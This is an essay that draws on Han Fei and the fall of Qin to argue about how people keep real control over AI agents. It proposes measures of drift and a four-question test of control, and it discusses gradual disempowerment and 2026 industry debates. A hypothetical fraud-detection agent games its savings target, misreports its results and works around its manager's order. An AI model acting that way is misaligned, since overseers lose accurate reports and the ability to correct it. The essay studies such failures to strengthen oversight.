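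The dying emperor had written to his eldest son, Fusu, telling him to come to the funeral. Zhao Gao, a palace official who looked after the imperial seal, still had the letter. He, Li Si and a younger son, Huhai, kept the emperor's death secret. Officials kept bringing business and food to the emperor's carriage, and eunuchs inside approved the business. The plotters then forged an edict that made Huhai the heir and a letter that ordered Fusu to kill himself, which he did.

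Zhao Gao had seen a government carry on without a living ruler before Huhai became the Second Emperor. He advised the young emperor to stay deep in the palace and settle business with him and a few attendants who knew the law. If the emperor held court, Zhao Gao argued, he might make mistakes, and his ministers would see his weaknesses. The emperor agreed and stopped holding court.

Li Si asked several times for a private audience, and the emperor refused. Li Si then sent him a written warning that compared Zhao Gao to Tian Chang and Zihan, the two usurpers in chapter 7 of the Han Feizi. The emperor told Zhao Gao about the warning. Zhao Gao accused Li Si of treason, and the emperor put Zhao Gao in charge of the case. Zhao Gao had Li Si beaten until he confessed.

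The emperor tried to check Li Si's confession, but Zhao Gao had already sent his own followers to the prison disguised as imperial inspectors, and had ordered another beating whenever Li Si told them the truth. When a real inspector came, Li Si thought he was another impostor and repeated the confession. Executioners cut Li Si in half in 208 BCE. Zhao Gao became chancellor and decided everything.

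The following year Zhao Gao tested how far his power went. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the people around him. Some kept quiet, some said horse and some said deer, and Zhao Gao later punished those who had said deer. Zizhi had used his question about a white horse to learn which attendants would lie to please him, whereas Zhao Gao wanted to find the people who would contradict him and get rid of them. The emperor could see the animal for himself and had heard several officials disagree with his chancellor, but he seems to have done nothing.

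Zhao Gao had been telling the emperor that the rebels in the east were only bandits. After the rebels defeated Qin's main army, the emperor sent a messenger to reproach Zhao Gao. Fearing punishment, Zhao Gao sent soldiers into the palace, and they forced the emperor to kill himself. Before he died, the emperor asked the one eunuch still with him why he hadn't told him the truth sooner. The eunuch answered that he was alive only because he had kept quiet.

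Unlike Tian Chang, Zhao Gao did not need to be popular. He relied mainly on three of Han Fei's five blocks. He controlled what the emperor heard, issued the orders, and filled the court with people who were afraid to oppose him.

### Whether the emperor followed Han Fei

Zhao Gao's advice sounds like chapter 5 of the *Han Feizi*, in which the ruler hides himself so that nobody can exploit what he reveals. The Second Emperor seems to have known the book. Watson notes that historical records show him quoting its chapter "The Five Vermin". In the *Shiji* he uses the quotation to ask why an emperor should live as roughly as the legendary kings did.

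Han Fei wanted the ruler to hide from his ministers but keep watching them, and Chapter 8 warns him never to put all his trust in one man. The Second Emperor of Qin hid without taking these precautions. He hid from everyone except Zhao Gao, the minister he most needed to watch, and gave him control of his audiences, his reports and the investigation of Zhao Gao's chief rival. He also punished an envoy who told him about the rebellion, so later envoys told him that all was well.

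His father, the First Emperor, had also hidden, by keeping his whereabouts secret. In *The Grand Scribe's Records* (1994), an English translation of part of the *Shiji*, a scholar tells him that he will obtain the elixir of long life only if nobody knows where he is staying. The emperor connected his palaces with walled corridors and made it a capital crime to reveal his location. Once he remarked that his chancellor's retinue was too large, and the chancellor soon reduced it. The emperor realised that an attendant had talked. When none of them would admit it, he had everyone who had been near him at the time killed.

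The First Emperor of Qin kept out of sight, but two scholars who fled his court complained that he decided everything himself, measured his paperwork by weight and did not rest until he had finished the day's quota. His son, the Second Emperor, also kept out of sight but did very little work. Neither followed Han Fei's advice to leave the work to ministers and check the results.

Watson writes in his introduction that Legalism "was tried and found wanting". In a preface written some thirty years later, he suggests that the harshness and ineptness of Qin's rulers may have been more to blame than the doctrine, and he points out that the First Emperor ignored Han Fei's advice to name an heir early. Judged by the text of the *Han Feizi*, the Second Emperor abused the doctrine. The abuse was easy to fall into, because staying in the palace is pleasant, comparing reports is tedious, and nobody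 outside the palace can tell whether a hidden ruler is comparing them.

The historians who preserved this story had reasons to make Qin look bad. Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin, and *Selectivity in Imaging the First Emperor* (Brashier, 2008) describes his view of the First Emperor as much more negative than that of modern popular culture. Sima Qian also blamed Qin's rulers for introducing the practice of burying living people with the dead in 678 BCE, but excavations show that it existed centuries earlier, under the Shang dynasty.

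Tong (2021) argues in *Framing the Qin collapse* that Sima Qian and his father reworked their sources to support two lessons: that abandoning the practices of the ancients leads to disaster, and that Qin fell because its emperors would not take advice and its ministers failed to give it. A story about an emperor who refuses to see his chancellor fits the second lesson so closely that it may have been shaped to support it.

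Tong compares the *Shiji* with the *Zhao Zheng shu*, an early bamboo-strip manuscript that also describes Qin's fall. In the manuscript, the First Emperor approves Huhai as his heir, so there is no forged edict. But after each of four speeches of advice, the manuscript repeats that Huhai "did not listen", which somewhat supports the picture of an isolated emperor, although its author was teaching a lesson too. The private conversations are harder to believe because it is unclear who could have recorded them.

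### Five signs an organisation can measure

An organisation can lose the same things to an AI agent even if the agent does not scheme as Zhao Gao did. The measures below are an attempt to turn Han Fei's five blocks into numbers for the insurer. No study has tested them, and the thresholds are only examples.

| What Han Fei's ruler loses | What the insurer can measure | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
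| Information | Share of managers' reports that agents wrote and nobody checked against the original records | 50 per cent in a month |
| Resources | Share of spending that no person decided | 5 per cent in a month |
| Command | Share of instructions to agents that come from other agents | 85 per cent, or any instruction that nobody can trace to a person's request |
| Credit for good deeds | Share of claimants who dealt only with the agent | 70 per cent |
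| Supporters | Employees who can settle a set of test claims correctly without the agent | Fewer than ten |

A person has decided to spend money if they approved the payment or placed the order behind it. Suppose the coding agent orders extra computing and the invoice agent pays the bill. Both agents may be within their limits, but nobody at the insurer has decided to spend the money.

Agents will issue a large share of the instructions from the start. If people begin 200 runs a day and each run starts three sub-agents, agents issue 600 of the 800 instructions, or 75 per cent. The share reaches 85 per cent when each run starts nearly six sub-agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit a sub-agent many steps away from her request. They call for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, which the insurer would need to trace an instruction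 to its origin.

Customers who deal only with the agent may be happy, as Tian Chang's neighbours were with his grain. But if the agent handles every conversation, the insurer learns what its customers think only from the agent. An employee could phone twenty randomly chosen claimants a month and ask what happened.

The threshold of ten employees is based on an estimate of their workload. If 120 claims a day are too urgent to wait, and one person can settle 12, the insurer needs ten people to get through a day without the agent.

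When a measure crosses its threshold, a named manager should decide what to do and write down why. She might reasonably decide to let agents write 60 per cent of the reports. The thresholds stop being useful if she raises them every time the insurer crosses one.

### Losing power to nobody in particular

Han Fei's ruler loses power to people who want it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose power to AI even if no AI system tries to take it. They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. People secure this partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but it also happens because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

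If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose influence as workers and as consumers, because strikes give them less leverage and lower earnings leave them less to spend. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has little reason to care about its citizens' views. This would require a large change in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and that labour's share of the economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century.

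Competition pushes companies to hand control to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so careful companies shrink. Companies also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover harder to avoid later. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer for much of this time while losing their say over what the economy is for. In a worse version, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

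Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not notice and stop this transfer of power, because each system puts pressure on the others. For example, voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence both the state and public opinion. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

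Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, bans and political movements. In his view, the society they describe slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

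People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is right that people will fight over AI, which makes a slow, unopposed decline less likely. But he does not show that the people who want to keep human control would win. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, the users who protested wanted the model back. Jedlička also presents his historical comparisons as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how probable each future is.

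The dispute is easier to settle inside one company, where opposition depends on somebody noticing. Employees cannot object to unapproved spending if nobody counts it. Competition still matters, because an insurer that measures all five signs and keeps ten people's skills in practice has higher costs than one that doesn't. Its managers may face pressure to drop the checks in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

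Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that most people are unlike Han Fei's ruler. His power comes from his position, whereas ordinary people have influence partly because others need their work, so they are more like his farmers and soldiers.

### When people lose the skill

The fifth sign is the hardest to reverse, because an insurer can change a payment limit in a minute but may need years to train a claims specialist. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that when a machine takes over routine work, people are left with the rare, difficult cases and are out of practice at handling them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and warns that new users may never learn enough to step in when an agent fails. Experts also rely on agents too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent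 to write in an unfamiliar language.

Some of the evidence is self-reported. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, in which people reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI at work. People can make less effort without losing a skill, and the lower effort may simply mean that the tool is useful.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors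 had been using the AI for only a few months.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster at the tasks. The experiment was small and short, but it measured understanding directly. Participants who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who just had it write the code.

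*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the most visible kind of harm, because someone who used to do well on an assessment now does worse. The loss is visible only if somebody assesses people without the AI. The Polish doctors' decline showed up because they still did some procedures unaided. A newcomer who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison, so the insurer also needs to compare new staff with earlier recruits.

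Tomašev and colleagues propose that delegation systems occasionally give people tasks an agent could do more efficiently, so that they stay in practice. For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and assign tasks slightly beyond their current ability. An agent might supply a template at first and give less help as the person improves. They also suggest that experts explain their judgements in writing, or list in advance how a decision could go wrong.

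This practice would take less staff time than it might seem. If ten employees each settle five disputed injury claims a month without the agent, at three hours per claim, that takes 150 hours, roughly one person's working month. The insurer should choose the claims at random, since managers will otherwise hand out easy ones.

Staff may still lose one skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may always delegate the same narrow task first and lose that skill before any other. At the insurer, that task could be reading medical reports. The paper identifies no sure remedy, partly because the task people most like to hand over is often the one that frees most of their attention. The insurer could at least include long medical reports in the practice claims and make sure nobody summarises them first.

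Without such practice, an employee may go on approving decisions that she can no longer judge. Tomašev and colleagues warn against keeping people in a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability. This employee would hold a title like that of Han Fei's ruler, but she would also take the blame that he left to his ministers.

### A south-pointing marker

Gradual change is hard to see if the insurer compares each month only with the one before. Suppose agents write 20 per cent of managers' reports in January, and the share rises by 2 percentage points a month. An alarm set to go off at a monthly rise of 5 points would still not have gone off after two years, when agents would be writing 68 per cent. An alarm set at 15 points above the January level would go off after eight months.

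A fixed starting figure is therefore the simplest south-pointing marker. The insurer has to record the figure before delegating the work and keep it where the agents can't alter it. Someone must also be able to read it without an agent's help. A bank statement meets this last requirement better than an agent's spending summary.

The insurer needs a separate way to detect changes in judgement. Before the claims agent starts work, the insurer could set aside 200 claims that experienced employees have already decided, with their reasons, and store them where the agent cannot access them. Suppose the employees refused 12 per cent of these claims. Two years later, the agent refuses 19 per cent of the same claims, and the employees, who have been reading its drafts every day, refuse 18 per cent. If the insurer compared only the agent with the employees, it would conclude that the agent was working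 well, but comparing both with the old decisions shows that both have become stricter.

The marker will go out of date as laws and repair prices change. When the insurer replaces the marker, it should keep the old set and have an employee explain where the new decisions differ, because otherwise each update could hide some of the drift. The stricter decisions may be better if the original employees were paying fraudulent claims, but then a manager should examine the refusals and adopt the stricter standard openly.

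## Whether a ruler who only checks results still rules

Scholars of the *Han Feizi* disagree about whether its king is ruling when he compares results with promises. A similar doubt applies to an insurer with a fixed starting figure. It can tell how far it has drifted from that figure, but it may have had little control to begin with.

### Graham's elementary computer

In *Disputers of the Tao* (1989), the sinologist A. C. Graham wrote that in Han Fei's scheme the ministers have all the ideas and do all the work, while the ruler checks their results against their proposals and rewards or punishes them. Graham said that such a ruler "has no functions which could not be performed by an elementary computer", and he asked whether it was the ministers who ruled.

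Han Fei leaves the king very few choices. The king may not promote a man because he likes him, forgive an official who overstepped with good intentions, or reward a surplus. Once he knows the promise and the result, he only has to apply the standard. *Universal Bureaucratic State as the Sole Agent of Justice* similarly describes Han Fei's goal as impersonal machinery that would dispense reward and punishment automatically, with as little interference from the ruler as possible.

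Graham's remark goes too far in one respect. If one minister proposes a bridge and another a canal, and the treasury can pay for only one, someone has to choose between them, and the king cannot do so by comparing results with promises. Han Fei says little about how the king should choose.

Another possible reply to Graham, that comparing takes judgement, is weaker now than it was in 1989. An elementary computer could not have decided whether a bridge that stands but sways counts as repaired, but a current AI model could make a reasonable attempt, given an engineer's report.

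### All-powerful and cancelled

Pines explains the puzzle by separating the king's office from the man who holds it. As an institution, the king stands above criticism, and his interest is the same as the public's. The man on the throne is often mediocre. To stop his flaws from harming the state, Han Fei makes the office all-powerful and asks the man to disappear into it. His promised reward in chapter 29 is a utopia so peaceful that the yearly records stay blank.

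In Pines's view, most political thinkers of the period wanted to show the monarch the utmost respect while ruling the realm in his place. Han Fei also left the king no personal role in ruling, but he had told him that ministers were his mortal enemies, so no one was fit to replace him.

The historian Hsiao Kung-chuan read the book differently. In his reading, Han Fei demands absolute obedience and makes the ruler the sole standard of politics. Hsiao thought such a ruler would have to be extraordinary, able to see through every villainy, control all his officials and never give in to his own tastes. He found that very few rulers in two thousand years of empire came close. Pines traces some of Hsiao's hostility to a wish to rid Confucianism of a doctrine of submission, which Hsiao blamed on the Legalists.

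Hsiao and Graham can both find support in the text. A ruler needs little more than a clerk's care to match name and result as chapter 5 describes, but he needs cunning and constant vigilance to set the traps and give the puzzling orders of chapter 30. Han Fei asks him to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a ruler an "entrapped sovereign", who has godlike power but must refrain from activity to keep it.

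Other scholars ask whom the arrangement serves. Goldin argues that the "public interest" in the *Han Feizi* is really the ruler's self-interest. Wang Hsiao-po and Leo Chang think that Han Fei may have cared about order and some security for everyone, and elevated the ruler for the people's benefit. Bárcenas (2013), in *Han Fei's Enlightened Ruler*, also rejects the charge of tyranny and argues that Han Fei's ideal ruler serves a peaceful society under law. Ren writes in *Han Fei and the Theoretical Gestalt of Operationalized Politics* that most scholars blame Han Fei for advocating absolute monarchy, and many hold him responsible for China's difficulty in moving to democracy.

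Romain Graziani's *Monarch and Minister* (2015) focuses more on Han Fei's predicament, which was that he had to accept absolute submission to a man who was "more often than not totally unqualified for the exercise of supreme command".

Pines's reading seems the most convincing because it explains why the book emphasizes the king's power so heavily yet shows contempt for kings. But if the office is supreme and the man in it does nothing, whoever speaks for the office rules, as Zhao Gao did under the Second Emperor of Qin.

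### One bad generation in a thousand

In chapter 40, Han Fei defends relying on law and the power of position against critics who want to wait for a worthy ruler. He says that sages such as Yao and Shun and tyrants such as Jie and Zhou each appear once in a thousand generations. A state that relies on law and position will therefore have one disastrous generation in a thousand, under the tyrant, while a state that waits for a sage will have only one orderly generation.

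This is a good argument against waiting for sages, but Han Fei's count assumes that average kings keep to the law, and he admits that calamity follows when they don't. If one average king in five abandons the law, about 200 generations in a thousand will go badly, which is far fewer than 999 but too many to be the rare accident Han Fei describes.

Average kings also have reason to give up, because most people would find it tiring to live like the ruler Han Fei describes. *A mediocre ruler must rule* (2025) starts from Han Fei's observation that most rulers have mediocre talent, and finds that his analogies portray the ruler as paranoid.

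A bad generation can also end a state before the good ones can follow. The Qin empire outlived its Second Emperor by only a few months, so it never had the hundreds of orderly generations that were supposed to make up for him.

Companies have good reason to design oversight for average managers, since few can put an expert in charge of every AI agent. But if a thousand companies license the same model and an update makes it worse, they may all have failures at the same time.

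### When software does the checking

Graham's computer is a practical possibility for AI agents. Anthropic's classifier already stops dangerous commands far more often than its human testers did. The insurer could have a program compare every claims decision with the written standard, widen the agent's permissions after a good quarter and narrow them after a bad one. An employee who had already given the ministers' work to an agent would then also have handed over the king's work of checking results and adjusting permissions.

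Han Fei's arguments would not help a human ruler keep the post, because a program has no relatives to favour and cannot reveal plans by talking in its sleep. Shen Dao's argument supports having a single final authority, but it doesn't require that authority to be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument by comparing the state to an army, where a clear chain of command matters more than having the best possible commander.

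The case for keeping a person involved has to rest on the purpose of the work. Shen Dao thought the king existed for the sake of the realm, and an insurer likewise exists partly for the people it insures. They can reasonably demand that a person adopt its decisions and be accountable for them. Even if a program does all the checking, this leaves people with the power to set aims, change the standards and stop the work.

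A program can confirm that an agent cut an insurer's payouts by 5 per cent, as promised, but comparing the result with the promise can't settle whether the insurer should have wanted the cut. An AI model can suggest aims and argue for them, perhaps very well, but the insurer's directors should decide which to adopt because they must answer for the result.

Han Fei says more about changing the standards. In chapter 18, which Bárcenas quotes, he says that whether to keep an old standard depends on whether it is still useful. He also tells a story about a farmer in Song who put down his plough to watch a tree stump in his field for rabbits, because one had run into it and broken its neck. Han Fei was mocking scholars who wanted to govern by the methods of ancient kings. The story also applies to a program that still enforces a limit on repair costs years after prices have doubled, and reports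 that the agent is complying perfectly.

Han Fei's king punishes a minister when the result differs from the promise. A person in charge of AI agents also needs to be able to stop work that is going exactly as promised, because she may realise that she asked for the wrong thing. Graham's computer would never stop such work, since it would detect no mismatch with the promise.

All three powers can become formalities. A manager who adopts every aim an agent drafts and approves every new standard it suggests would still appear to be in charge.

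### A test of real control

Under one proposed test, a person controls a decision only if she learns the facts that would change it, understands the alternatives, can act in time, and would get a different outcome by giving a different order. This test is not an established legal or technical standard.

The Second Emperor's case shows that a ruler needs the relevant facts in time to act on them. While he believed the rebels were only bandits, he had the authority to dismiss Zhao Gao but saw no reason to. By the time he understood, soldiers were in his palace. A manager needs only the facts that would change her mind, and she can often list them before the work starts.

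She needs to understand the alternatives because an agent can make the choice for her by describing only one workable plan, or by presenting the plan it favours beside two bad ones. She doesn't have to know how the model works, but she does need to know roughly what the downsides of each option are and who would bear them.

The last question helps identify authority that exists only on paper, as Duke Jian's did once Tian Chang had won over his officials. The insurer can test a manager's authority by running its agent on the same 300 old claims under two different orders. Suppose its staff work out that a more generous rule for hire cars should change 45 of the decisions. If 44 change, the manager's order works, but if only 6 do, the agent is following something else.

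The test applies to kinds of decisions, so a manager can control the rule for paying claims without knowing about each claim. It may still seem too strict, because many heads of large companies would fail it for much of what their companies do. But if a manager fails the test even for the rule, it seems right to conclude that she doesn't control the rule, and the same is true of the head of a company that employs only people.

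A manager can acceptably pass the test without ever intervening, though this may also seem too lenient. If she could change the outcome, looks at the facts and leaves the agent alone, she is practising non-activity as Han Fei meant it. How often she overrules the agent is weak evidence by itself, since she might never do so because the agent is good or because she has stopped reading. A more serious limitation is that a tyrant could pass easily, because the test shows only whether somebody has control and not whether she uses it well.

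### Hail damage and suspected fraud

Suppose the insurer has two more agents, each with its own manager. Each manager sets the aim, judges the results and can dismiss the agent, but does not decide individual cases. The figures are invented.

After a hailstorm, 6,000 customers claim for dented cars, and an AI agent approves 300 claims a day. The manager in charge of hail claims has told it to pay up to £1,500 per claim based on photographs alone. She decided in advance to change this rule if the agent overpaid by more than 10 per cent on average. To check this, she has independent mechanics inspect 60 of the cars each week. She knows that the main alternative, inspecting every car, would cost £90 a car and keep people waiting for three weeks. Payments go out two working days after approval, and only she can change the limit in the payment system.

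On the first Friday, the mechanics report that the average payment of £1,000 is £150 too high. She lowers the limit and freezes the queue. Of the 1,500 claims the agent approved that week, 900 have been paid and 600 are still in the queue, so the insurer has lost about £135,000. Inspecting all 6,000 cars would have cost £540,000. She meets the standard on all four questions. She accepted the risk of a loss this size when she chose weekly inspections, and she stopped it from growing.

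The fraud manager's agent chooses which claimants to investigate. It promised to save £2 million in a year and reports saving exactly that, so Han Fei's ruler would reward it. But the agent counts every claim abandoned during an investigation as a fraud prevented. A thousand people gave up claims worth £2,000 on average. Nobody has asked how many of them were honest, so the report omits the fact most likely to change the manager's mind.

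She also fails on the other questions. The agent has never shown her another way of looking for fraud. She sees results once a quarter, and someone who came under investigation in January may have given up by March. When she orders the agent to halve the number of investigations, it still has to meet the savings target, so it sends the same people requests for more documents instead, and they wait just as long.

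The fraud manager can still dismiss the agent, and that would change the outcome. She controls whether the insurer uses the agent, but not how the insurer treats the people it suspects. To gain that control, she could have someone phone 50 people each month who gave up, compare the agent with a simpler method on old cases, and change the savings target along with the order.

### Who takes the blame

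In chapter 5, Han Fei's king takes the credit for success, and his ministers take the blame for failure. This is partly fair, since the ministers proposed the work and carried it out. But it also means the king's reputation doesn't suffer when he appoints the wrong man or sets up a bad system of reports.

An AI agent cannot compensate a victim by taking the blame, so people look for a human to blame and often settle on the nearest one. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation they had rarely practised.

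A later crash fits her description in some ways. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some blame, because she could have seen Herzberg and braked. But Uber controlled the conditions that made inattention likely. It had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and the National Transportation Safety Board also criticised the company's oversight of its drivers.

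Civil courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, much as Han Fei's king leaves the blame to a minister. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

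Juries can also divide the blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and had reached for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Some legislatures have passed similar laws. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute other points, such as whether the harm was foreseeable. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. But the directive covers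 injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so someone whose insurance claim an agent wrongly refused would probably have to rely on her contract with the insurer.

Developers face less pressure from the US government. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

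The four questions could help divide the blame more fairly. If an employee at the insurer clicks "approve" on investigations the fraud agent has chosen, with no time to read them and no other option, she should carry little of the blame. But a manager should not escape blame by arranging to know nothing. Whoever had the power to demand better reports or more time should answer for not doing so, and at the insurer that would include the fraud manager and the executives above her.

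### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of AI companies are now arguing about how much authority people should hand over to AI. On 25 November, Axios published an article by Madison Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. It reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. It also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions.

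Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Axios stood by its report.

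Amodei also complained that rival executives repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover to AI, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Amodei's 2024 essay is weaker support for that inference, because it described one possible future without calling for it. Still, an AI system that decided how to share out an economy's resources would be governing, whatever values it used.

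Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the disagreement hides a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will come to run companies and governments. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and stated that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he rejects the consensus, partly because AI has eliminated fewer jobs than its adherents would have predicted. But employment is weak evidence about control, since people can keep their jobs and still approve whatever an agent proposes.

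Amodei's distinction is close to Han Fei's division between the ruler and his ministers, and it works well for a single task. A car that drives a passenger to the address she chose does not govern her. The distinction works less well for an agent that completes the same task a hundred thousand times. If an AI agent handling insurance claims gradually becomes stricter, it changes how the insurer treats its customers, even though each decision was only a task. Democratic processes can also keep their legal supremacy while the people in them lose control, much as the king in Pines's account loses his personal power while his office remains supreme. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Legislators could then still vote, but they would not understand the alternatives.

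The distinction is hardest to apply when the task is to build the next AI system, because the result may affect who makes later decisions. Amodei accepts this and wants meaningful human supervision of such work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September. Anthropic's staff could let Claude write all the code and still understand the important choices and be able to stop a training run, so the figure does not show that they have lost control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could each provide better evidence of control by ordering their research agents to take a step that would noticeably slow the work, and publishing whether the agents did it.
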